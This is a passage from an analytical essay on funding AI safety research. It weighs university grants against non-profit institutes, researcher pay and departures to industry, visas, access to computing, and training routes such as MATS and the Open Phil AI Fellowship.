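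Researchers who choose their own problems can also spread the risk of error. Suppose that ten academics each have a 20% chance of independently picking the useful line, and that anyone who picks it has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A director who is right 60% of the time and puts ten staff on one line has a 60% chance, despite much better judgement. But if the academics all like the same problems and choose the same line, their chance falls to 20%. An institute can also divide its staff between several lines, and a donor can fund several institutes whose directors disagree.

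### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

A donor could try to choose the topic while still paying academic salaries by offering grants for that topic only. In the model, a modest reward sways academics who only slightly prefer something else, but a reward large enough to sway everyone costs at least as much as hiring staff.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. He used calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each of which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. The data covered about 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Only about one pairing in 1,800 led to an application.

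For each pairing, an algorithm scored the similarity between the text of the call and the scientist's earlier publications. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the competition a scientist could expect. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the extra money needed to offset a given drop in similarity.

To move a scientist's next project by one standard deviation, a funder has to offer about four times as much money. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. This is a fairly small change of topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between going on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and going on to a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. According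 to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a funding call affects the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

To measure how grants changed scientists' research, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. In a summary for LSE, Myers reports that the winners published more, and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a typical PhD fellowship.

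These estimates may overstate the cost for AI safety. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, and a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who moves into safety can usually keep the same computers and programming tools, and many of the same methods. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps that scientists had neglected, so the topics may have been unusually unappealing to scientists. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra money.

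The estimates still suggest that donors should use academic grants to fund researchers whose work is already close to AI safety, because drawing in those whose work is far away costs much more. The difference in cost fits the claim in the 2011 exchange that academics rarely take up a new agenda, although Myers studied established biomedical fields, not philosophers at Oxford.

### Calls for AI safety proposals

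Funders have recently run several large calls open to newcomers. Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on one of them. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics. It also reported that many researchers had switched into safety in recent years and done useful work, but gave no number.

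Open Philanthropy (2025) steered applicants with a guide to 21 research areas. It marked its favourites with a star and areas where proposals would have to meet a high standard with a dagger. The guide advised anyone considering several topics to avoid those marked with a dagger. A funder can influence what is studied a good deal this way without employing anyone, but unlike a director, it can't change the topic once the work has begun.

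The UK's Alignment Project attracted an even broader range of applicants. In its grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, AISI welcomed researchers who might never have considered the subject. UK AISI reports about 800 applications from 42 countries. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. With £27 million for 60 projects, the average award is about £450,000. The scientists in Myers's study would have wanted several times that amount to change their research by 30%.

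One explanation is that many of these researchers did not have to change their work very much. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying their own field, the economics of incentives and information, to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing whether a training method that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague makes AI systems more predictable. Applying familiar tools to a new problem is probably much easier than learning new ones, but it also means that the funder gets research on the parts of AI safety that existing tools can address.

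Application numbers are weak evidence that academics have changed direction. UK AISI has not said how many of its applicants worked at universities or how many were new to safety. Another of its programmes drew over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, but the applicants included businesses and non-profits as well as universities. Applying can also take little effort, as when Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at first. A better test would follow applicants' papers for several years, as Myers did.

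The funding would also have to continue. When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. If Myers's result applies here, some of the first winners will return to their old subjects when their grants end.

Universities have started to treat AI safety as a source of income. In March 2026, an Ohio State University fundraiser briefed faculty on open calls from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). One Schmidt Sciences call offered $5 million or more for research on understanding and controlling risks from advanced AI. The university's researchers had already won over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving and a $500,000 safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. Seminars like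 this help academics find funding, but they also attract people who will relabel their existing work as safety research.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that the field makes too little use of academics. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, and they often have weaker commercial reasons to fund basic safety science than to improve their products. On this view, company managers may know which work is useful to the company and still neglect work that would be useful to everyone else.

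### Publication and the 2022 debate

Academics in the model follow their curiosity, but real academics also need to publish papers, especially before they have tenure. In 2022, people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for donors and researchers, argued about how this pressure affects AI safety research.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, the post that began the debate, called for AI safety to become a respected academic field. It conceded that universities are slow and bureaucratic, that academics too often race to publish, and that peer review is poor. But it argued that publishing also forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them regular feedback. AI safety badly needed this, the post said, because vague problems were keeping excellent researchers away.

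A commenter named Simon thought the same incentives would push researchers towards the wrong problems. People who have to publish choose work they can do with current AI systems, and neglect longer and more uncertain work. They also pick smaller problems they can finish quickly, then get good at those without understanding the main difficulty. Simon thought the field needed a few exceptional researchers who deeply understood the whole problem much more than it needed many very good ones. Simon added that academia might solve the problem in 100 years, but "we need it in 10".

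The post's author replied that some of this would happen but would still be an improvement, since the field could hardly measure its progress. The author also doubted that work on current systems was wasted, because deep learning, the method behind them, looked like the only viable route to much more capable AI. That view has held up better than Simon's prediction that advanced AI would probably be quite different from current systems. The calls of 2025 and 2026 largely concern language models built with deep learning.

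Simon thought AI safety was at an early stage but wanted to look outside universities, which seems to conflict with the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which early work belongs in universities. The two views are compatible if academics are really working for publication. An untenured researcher who must produce several papers a year isn't free in the model's sense, even if no manager gives orders. A tenured professor or an independent researcher with an unrestricted grant comes closer. Aghion and colleagues asked whether rewards based on citations focus scientists on the right projects or merely create fads, but left the question for later work. Fads would be harmful in a field this uncertain because they lead many researchers to pursue the same idea, which removes the main advantage of letting them choose.

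Another participant proposed that people already working on AI safety define the problems and academics solve them. The proposal was modelled on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that gave computer scientists a clear target and that a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. A commenter named Lukas doubted that anyone could divide up AI safety so neatly, because simplifying the problem without losing what mattered might be the hardest part. Lukas expected progress at this stage to come from one person or a close-knit group, which is an argument for an institute.

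The safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether academics were better even at well-defined problems, citing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network by examining its parts. Byrnes wrote that the field had been well defined for at least two years, but that Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The post's author answered that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both examples are fair, and the answer depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field.

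Byrnes mainly replied that nobody should expect a general answer. Some safety projects and some people clearly suit a university, and others clearly don't. A professor who already has a post and students can readily work on safety there, while someone without the usual credentials can't. Byrnes also separated two questions that the debate had combined. Persuading academics to work on AI safety seemed well worth trying, but Byrnes strongly expected that a given person would get more done as an employee of a non-profit than as a graduate student. The post's author agreed that people should decide case by case. Byrnes's estimate about individuals is best read as an informed opinion, because the reply carried a conflict-of-interest note and nobody in the discussion offered systematic data.

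Byrnes suspected that an endowed chair in AI safety would pay for no new research, and that the university would just add "AI safety" to press releases and CVs. With a grant for a particular project under a named professor, the donor can judge the plan and compare it with projects elsewhere. Myers's findings also support funding such projects, since a professor already doing the work needs no payment to change direction. But the donor then has to judge the research well, the same skill that managers are assumed to have in the model.

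## Whom can universities and institutes recruit and keep?

A donor's money produces research only if good people take the job and stay in it. Universities and institutes compete for these people with each other and with AI companies, which pay far more than either. A university can offer tenure, students, a title that people outside the field recognise, and the right to choose one's own subject. An institute's jobs are usually less secure, but they involve little or no teaching, the colleagues all work on AI safety, and the pay can exceed a university's salary scale.

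### Pay

Computing departments in the United States paid newly hired assistant professors a median nine-month salary of $128,000 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, which covers 259 of these hires. With grant money for all three summer months at the same monthly rate, a professor would earn about $171,000. A donor can therefore raise a professor's pay by up to a third without endowing anything, if the university allows it.

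Non-profit institutes have no common pay scale. If a researcher-year costs $300,000, as assumed earlier, and an institute spends $75,000 of that on rent, managers and computing, it has $225,000 left for salary and benefits. With benefits at 40% of salary, it can offer about $160,000. That is close to a new professor's full-year pay and slightly above the top of the salary range that Berkeley's safety group advertised in February 2026.

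The gap between government and university pay is clearest in Britain. In 2025, UK AISI advertised research scientist jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. Even the lowest figure is above York's top offer for its lecturer in AI safety, although London costs more to live in.

Companies pay much more than universities and institutes do. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) put the total compensation of AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000. That figure covers AI researchers in general, but company safety teams hire from the same pool. Anthropic's 2025 job postings for alignment researchers offered base salaries of around $300,000 or more.

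| Post | Yearly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc, US computing department | $66,504 | Median, 2025, reported as nine months' pay |
| New assistant professor, US computing department | $128,000 | Median, 2025, nine months |
| Full professor, US computing department | $203,943 | Median, 2025, nine months |
| Research scientist, Berkeley safety group | $124,200–156,000 | Job notice, 2026 |
| Researcher, non-profit institute | About $160,000 | Derived from an assumed budget |
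| Lecturer in AI safety, York | £45,413–55,755 | Job notice |
| Research scientist, UK AISI | About £65,000–145,000 | Job notices, 2025 |
| AI research scientist, company such as Meta | $335,000 | Total compensation, published 2024 |

An institute that tried to match $335,000 would spend around $500,000 per researcher-year, including benefits, rent and computing. It would employ 40% fewer researchers on the same budget.

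Offers reported in the press are larger still. Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers (Schneier on Security, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that some new PhDs with no professional experience were getting pay once reserved for directors and executives. No university or institute can match such offers, but very few people get them, and most of those people work on making AI more capable.

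### What researchers will give up for freedom

Some researchers turn down higher pay because they want to choose their own work and publish it. The best-known evidence is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which used biologists' job offers to examine whether companies pay scientists less if they let them pursue and publish their own research agenda. The 20–30% salary differences that Aghion and colleagues cite come from this study.

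A simple comparison of salaries doesn't show how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong researcher has one offer of $100,000 with freedom to publish and another of $120,000 without it, while a weaker researcher has offers of $70,000 with it and $85,000 without it. If the strong researcher takes the job with freedom and the weaker one takes the job without it, freedom appears to come with an extra $15,000, even though each researcher's offer with freedom was the lower one.

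Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once and comparing each person's offers. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. The result held when Stern left out offers from universities, so it doesn't simply reflect low academic salaries. It disappeared when Stern compared offers across different people, which is why earlier studies that compared scientists with one another could miss it.

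The pay difference may understate how much scientists value freedom. A company can gain from letting its staff publish, since scientists who take part in open research hear about useful discoveries earlier, and it may share some of that gain as higher pay. Stern's estimate combines this increase with the reduction scientists accept in return for freedom, so the reduction alone could be larger than the estimate.

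Applied to AI, the estimate would explain about half of the pay gap between companies and universities. A researcher who could earn $335,000 at a company and would give up 25% of it for freedom would accept about $251,000. A new assistant professor with full summer pay earns $171,000. Tenure, students, prestige or a wish to work on something important would have to make up the remaining $80,000. The calculation is rough because Stern studied biologists more than twenty years ago, and people who become professors probably care more about freedom than the average scientist with several offers.

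An institute can get some of the same discount. Stern's measure combines choosing a research agenda with publishing the results, but an employer can offer one without the other. An institute that chooses the topics but lets its staff publish freely keeps the control that donors pay for and still offers something many researchers want. Sauermann and Roach note that companies pay more when they restrict publication, and an institute that keeps its results secret should expect to do the same.

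Employers that attract people mainly with money may get less innovative work from them. Sauermann and Cohen studied more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in industry and found that a desire for intellectual challenge seemed to help innovation more than a desire for pay, even among people who put in similar effort. People with different motives probably differ in other ways too, so the study can't show that a pay rise would make anyone less inventive. But it suggests that a university or institute loses less than the salary gap implies when it fails to recruit the candidates who care most about money.

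### How many academics leave

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on moves out of universities. It links published papers to US Census Bureau employment records and follows 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies mostly relied on publication records, so they tended to lose track of researchers who left for companies and stopped publishing.

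By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academic AI researchers leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between about 2010 and 2021. Among those under 40, it was 6.6% in 2021. If the 2021 rates continued for five years, 16% of all academic AI researchers would leave, and 29% of those under 40. The 29% figure overstates the risk that a young professor will leave, because the data also include doctoral students who have published a paper, and many of them take a job elsewhere as soon as they graduate.

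"Industry" in this study means any employer other than a college or university, so a professor who left for a non-profit safety institute or a hospital would count as moving to industry. The figures therefore measure departures from universities, and some of the people who left could have joined institutes. But most of the growth in departures among younger researchers came from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, and no AI safety institute is that large. Between 2017 and 2021, the yearly rate of moves to these firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to smaller or younger organisations stayed flat.

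To estimate how leaving academia affects someone's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, matching them by field, age and year. Because both groups had changed jobs, they were more alike than movers and stayers would be. The researchers estimated that, three years after the move, those who went to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they otherwise would have and winning more than six times as many patents. Those who went to industry also earned 63% more than those who stayed in academia. Among scientists in all fields, the equivalent pay gain was 23%.

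When an average academic leaves for a company, a donor who pays for public research would therefore lose most of the papers that person would otherwise have published. AI safety may be different, since some companies publish much of their safety work, and a researcher who joins a company's safety team may well be more useful there. The data end in 2021 and don't separate safety researchers from others.

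The pay gap between the top AI researchers in industry and those in universities grew much faster than the rate at which academics left. After adjusting for inflation, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap became about five times as wide, yet more than 96% of academics stayed in any given year. Many of them may never have been offered top industry pay, but the figures fit Stern's finding that researchers care about more than money.

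University departments have nonetheless been shrinking. In departments that took part in successive surveys, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors by 5.4%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The survey doesn't show how much of the decline was due to hiring by companies, and retirements and tight budgets could have the same effect. There still appear to be plenty of candidates. The same departments awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in computer science, more than five times the number of new assistant professors in the salary data. Institutes and donors can recruit from the many graduates who won't get a professorship. That supply may shrink around 2030, because new doctoral enrolment fell by 15% in 2025.

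### What happens when a professor leaves

The most famous move from a university to industry is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2013 he sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his laboratory at the University of Toronto, and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever later moved to OpenAI, which paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

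Other academics kept their university posts or returned to them. Yann LeCun kept a part-time professorship at New York University while running Facebook's AI laboratory. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud and returned in 2018. Among safety researchers, David Duvenaud, one of the two Toronto professors with five-year chairs, led a team at Anthropic during a long leave, then returned to the university. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while continuing to head the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. About 70% of the academics whom Akcigit and colleagues followed were still in industry five years after leaving, so returning is fairly common.

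Granting leave lets a university keep a professor who would otherwise resign, and the professor may come back knowing how a company builds and tests its models. But somebody else has to supervise the students in the meantime, and a donor who endowed the professor's chair may find that the professor spends two of its first five years working for a company.

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, measured how the departure of AI professors affected students across North America. They counted 211 professors who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They then looked at the AI companies founded by 504 graduates of 84 universities.

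Universities that lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer AI founders. An increase of one standard deviation in departures four to six years before a class graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders in that class, and the start-ups its members created raised 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors.

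The timing suggests that the students lost teaching, because those already enrolled when the professor left had time to learn something first and those who arrived afterwards did not. Gofman and Jin also used winners of prestigious fellowships to check whether the best doctoral students had started going elsewhere, and found no evidence that they had. Founding a company is a poor measure of ability in AI safety research, but students in both fields need to learn advanced methods from someone who knows them.

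When a professor leaves an endowed chair, the university keeps the money and can eventually hire a successor, but new students would have nobody in the post to learn from during the search. An institute that loses its leading researcher also keeps its money, but it may struggle to continue a research plan that depended on that person's judgement.

Professors can also work for a company without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs after 2017. The study's data leave out most consulting, so the true share is probably higher. Outside income makes a university salary easier to accept, but the donor gets less of the professor's time.

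### Credentials and contracts

A university normally requires a doctorate for a professorship. A committee reads the candidates' publications and letters of recommendation, the department votes, and senior administrators approve the choice. This process protects a donor against an appointment based on friendship or enthusiasm. But it favors people who have published in established journals and conferences, and a committee may give little credit for important safety work that appeared only on a forum or inside a company.

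An institute can hire whomever its director thinks is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute has no degree. Neither does Chris Olah, the researcher Byrnes cited, who did most of his interpretability work at companies. A computer science department would have been very unlikely to give either of them a professorship at the start of his career. The same freedom lets an institute hire badly, and a small one may have nobody on staff who can notice.

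Universities do employ people without doctorates, such as software engineers, but they pay them on staff scales that companies easily beat. Donors have got around this by funding an outside employer to hire them. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, to hire machine learning engineers for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). This can be especially useful when a university is slow to hire or has frozen hiring, as Oxford eventually did for FHI.

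Universities also have less of an advantage in job security than tenure suggests. An assistant professor typically works for about six years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, and may have to leave if denied. A postdoc's contract is shorter still. For most young researchers, a university job is no more secure than one at an institute with three years of funding, and it pays less. A tenured professor who moves to an institute, however, gives up a job for life, and many institutes can promise a job only for as long as their latest grant lasts.

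Universities' prestige matters most to people who are not yet committed to AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under Stuart Russell, who already held a named professorship. It hoped that an academic centre would help establish the field and make it easier for researchers to enter. A student can join such a centre and still leave with a Berkeley doctorate that employers will recognise. Someone who spends the same five years at a little-known non-profit risks more if the subject or the organisation fails.

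### Visas

In the United States, immigration rules give universities an advantage that costs donors nothing. It could affect many candidates. Akcigit and colleagues followed AI researchers in industry between 2011 and 2021 and found that about 55% were born abroad, although some will have become citizens or permanent residents.

Many skilled foreign workers need an H-1B visa to work in the United States. Congress limits new ones to 85,000 a year for most employers, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, and the government holds a lottery when demand exceeds the limit. Universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit and government research organisations are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time of year. An independent safety institute may qualify for the exemption if research is a fundamental part of what it does, but one that mainly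 campaigns or runs courses may not.

AI companies have to enter the H-1B lottery. A rule adopted in December 2025 gave better-paid jobs a higher chance of selection, which favours companies that pay $300,000. The limit also helps exempt employers keep people, because a researcher who has only held an exempt H-1B normally has to win a place in the lottery before moving to a company on the same kind of visa.

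In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country, and universities were not generally exempt. The charge equals 78% of a new assistant professor's nine-month salary, but only 30% of what a company such as Meta pays a research scientist. It did not apply to people changing status within the country, so graduates of American universities became much cheaper to hire than equally good candidates abroad. The order was due to expire after twelve months unless the president extended it, so employers recruiting from overseas would need to check whether the charge still applies.

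Other visas avoid the lottery. Doctoral students enter on student visas, and universities can bring in visiting researchers on J-1 exchange visas. The O-1 visa, for people with extraordinary ability, has no yearly limit. Institutes and companies can both use it, but it requires evidence such as prizes or influential publications, which many promising young researchers don't yet have.

### Computing power and access to models

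A researcher who wants to run large experiments may choose an employer based on its computing power. According to figures Stanford HAI published in 2024, academics with any access to advanced AI chips typically had between one and eight, while researchers at companies could have thousands. Princeton had announced that it would buy 300 of the best chips then available, the same week Meta announced that it would buy 350,000.

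Donors have tried to narrow the gap by paying for computing. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended that grant. It had earlier recommended $1,443,540 for the company Hofvarpnir Studios to build and run a computing cluster that the laboratory would share with CHAI's researchers.

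The 2025 grant comes to about $863,000 a year. That is almost the yearly income of a $20 million chair at a 4.5% payout rate, so a donor who endows a chair for someone doing large experiments may need to pay for computing separately. Assuming, as a rough guess, that renting one advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour, the grant would keep 39 chips running day and night. Steinhardt's group would then have at least five times as many chips as the typical academic had in 2024, but far fewer than a large team at a company.

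NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a much bigger gift on 14 October 2026. In its press release, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million to Advance UK Agentic Safety and Security Research Over the Next Five Years*, the company promised computing worth $50 million a year for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Part of it will go to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD (under Oxford) and SOFAIR (under University College London), but most is meant for other British researchers in the field.

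At the same assumed price, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running, nearly eight times what Princeton bought but less than 1% of what Meta said it would buy in 2024. If the gift were shared equally among 60 research groups, the number the Alignment Project funded, each would have about 38 chips, almost the same as Steinhardt's laboratory. Gifts on this scale could give each safety research group in a whole country about as many chips as one well-funded American group.

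A few dozen chips would be enough for a lot of safety research. A group with that many can examine the inner workings of a medium-sized, publicly available model or retrain it to test a safety method, but it cannot train a model that competes with those of the leading companies. By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A researcher who wants to study how those models are made will still have good reason to join a company.

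The value of NVIDIA's gift also depends on unsettled details. The company will pay British cloud providers for the computing, but it has yet to choose them or agree the terms. Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that, a week after the announcement, Imperial had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit. A candidate choosing between a job at Imperial and one at a company could not yet count on a particular number of chips. The five-year term is more helpful, because it is long enough for a whole doctorate.

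Institutes can receive computing as well. The foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, has donated $108.3 million worth of computing to universities and non-profit research institutes, according to Observer. An institute can also buy computing from its own budget, and decide each year whether another researcher or more chips would be more useful. A professor whose grant is restricted to equipment usually can't spend it on a researcher instead.

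Chips don't give researchers access to a company's unreleased models or to the full workings of its released ones, though company staff may have both. Some government researchers have part of this access, since UK AISI tests leading developers' models before release. That helps UK AISI recruit people who would otherwise see a company as the only place to study the newest systems. A donor can't buy the same access for a university or institute unless a company agrees to give it.

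## How does each route train new researchers?

Universities and institutes also train many of the people they later compete to hire. A newcomer has to learn how to do research and the harder skill of choosing problems worth working on. Most people learn both by working under someone more experienced, so how well they learn depends heavily on how much of that person's time they get.

### Doctorates, training fellowships and junior jobs

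A doctorate takes about five years. A professor chooses the student, mostly on grades, references and any earlier research, and gradually lets them make more of the research decisions. To graduate, the student normally has to write several papers and defend a thesis. A new PhD has therefore taken at least one question from a vague idea to a result that other specialists accepted, and can apply for posts that involve supervising others.

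A training fellowship lasts only a few months, but selection can be elaborate. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. A language model screened out the applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest. On the experimental track, research skill counted for half of the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.6 for applicants whose experience was far from their chosen topics. The best 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. About 394 of them also took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*.

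A fellow typically leaves with one project, some results and a reference from the mentor. That is enough to show promise, but a few months probably rarely turn a beginner into an independent researcher. AI companies run similar programmes. OpenAI offers its safety fellows a stipend, computing resources and a mentor, and puts research ability ahead of credentials. Its programme runs from mid-September 2026 to early February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, so they miss one of the main attractions of a company job.

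A junior staff job has no fixed end date. The employer picks the person and the topic, and a manager who needs the results has a strong reason to supervise closely. But an employee can become very good at carrying out other people's plans without ever having to choose a research problem.

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, compared working there with graduate school in an online question session, *AMA* (2023). Cotra had been a researcher and then a grantmaker there, and thought it implausible that a doctorate would have been as useful. The drawback was having to invent a career path, whereas graduate students will certainly write papers and know that others will judge them. This is one successful person's view, from a session meant to attract job applicants, but Steven Byrnes also thought, in the 2022 debate, that most people would get more done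 at a non-profit than as a graduate student.

### How many people each route trains

The number of people who finish each year equals the number of places divided by the length of training in years. A professor with six students on five-year degrees graduates an average of 6 / 5 = 1.2 a year, and one who starts with no students graduates nobody for the first five years. Ten mentors at an institute who each take two trainees twice a year train 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 people a year, and the first finish within months.

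Ten mentors would train 40 people a year, more than three times the 12 who would graduate under ten professors. But if each placement lasts three months, the 40 trainees receive a total of 10 years of supervised work, while the professors' 60 students receive 60 years over the same period. A new PhD has had 20 times as much training as someone who has just finished a placement.

A fair comparison would count independent researchers. In a steady state, the mentors produce more of them if over 30% of their trainees become as capable as a new PhD. For a donor who starts from nothing and looks only ten years ahead, the threshold is 15%, because by then the professors would have graduated about 60 people and the mentors would have trained 400.

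Actual training fellowships have fewer trainees per mentor than the example. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. At that ratio, ten mentors running two rounds a year would train 24 people each year, and the steady-state threshold would rise to 50%.

Some people also train through both routes. Some fellowships recruit doctoral students or people who already have a PhD, and other trainees start a doctorate afterwards. Adding up the graduates of both routes would count these people twice.

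### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The best-documented attempt to train safety researchers through doctorates is the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy ran from 2018 to 2022. Open Philanthropy chose students for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central part of their research.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Commitment over five years |
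|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1,840,000 |

The figures for 2021 conflict. Open Philanthropy's notice gives four fellows and $1 million, but lists five names. Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, recorded five fellows and $1.3 million, which is more likely to be right. Using those figures, the programme supported 41 students for about $9 million, or around $220,000 each. This is less than the 2019 price, partly because some fellows were well into their degrees and the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in the last class.

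In 2021 about one applicant in 80 won a fellowship, compared with one in 18 for MATS in summer 2026. Asya Bergal's call for the last class offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students who already had funding could also apply, because Open Philanthropy wanted to build a community as well and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

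Fellows had a great deal of freedom in what they studied. Open Philanthropy gave applicants example topics centred on alignment, such as finding out what happens inside a model or making it behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, but it also encouraged applications on other subjects. Its basic aim was to let excellent researchers work out for themselves what would be valuable.

The fellowship interpreted this broadly in its early classes. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, had built the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, in the class of 2019, worked on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is closer to making AI more capable than to making it safe. None of the seven descriptions of the 2018 fellows mentions aligning AI with human values or intentions, compared with six of the eleven in 2022.

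Catherine Olsson, who worked on the programme, made the same point on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter had treated the fellows as young safety researchers while comparing several groups, including FHI's scholars, to argue that safety students at less famous universities were nearly as good. Olsson replied that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The commenter answered that if the fellows weren't expected to do safety research, the case for funding them must be quite different.

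A programme that pays for 41 safety researchers should be judged on their safety research, but one that introduces 41 very able machine learning students to safety could succeed even if most of them never work on it, provided that a few do important work or influence colleagues. The second aim is harder to test because almost any outcome can look consistent with it.

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up of all 41. The careers that are easy to trace went in several directions:

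- Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was by 2020 supervising a new fellow, Dami Choi, at the University of Toronto together with David Duvenaud. Aditi Raghunathan, from the same class, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.
- Dan Hendrycks went on to run the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI. Both are non-profits that do safety research.
- Ethan Perez and Collin Burns joined AI companies, where Cotra said in the *AMA* that they were pursuing ideas they had developed outside.
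- Noam Brown joined OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models.

These are the famous cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical fellow. They also don't show what the fellowship changed. Most of the fellows were already at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, and many would probably have finished a doctorate with other money. Hendrycks and Gleave might well have founded the same organisations without it.

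Open Philanthropy's list of its grants shows no class after 2022. It gave no public reason for stopping, but a shortage of staff is a likely one. According to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), Olsson and two colleagues who had run the technical safety programme left in 2021. Bergal, who had spent half her time on the area, looked after the smaller grants and the PhD fellowship, and later moved full-time to other work. Cotra began making grants in October 2022 and spent the first months on people who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A year later, the team still hadn't had time to open application forms or get to know academics who could work on safety.

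The fellowship seems to have stopped because nobody was free to run it. Money was not the obstacle, since Cotra estimated that the team had recommended about $25 million of technical safety grants in 2022 and could readily double that with more staff. Cotra also wrote that the team had nowhere near enough time to review what its large grants had achieved, which would explain why the five-year, $9 million experiment has no published evaluation.

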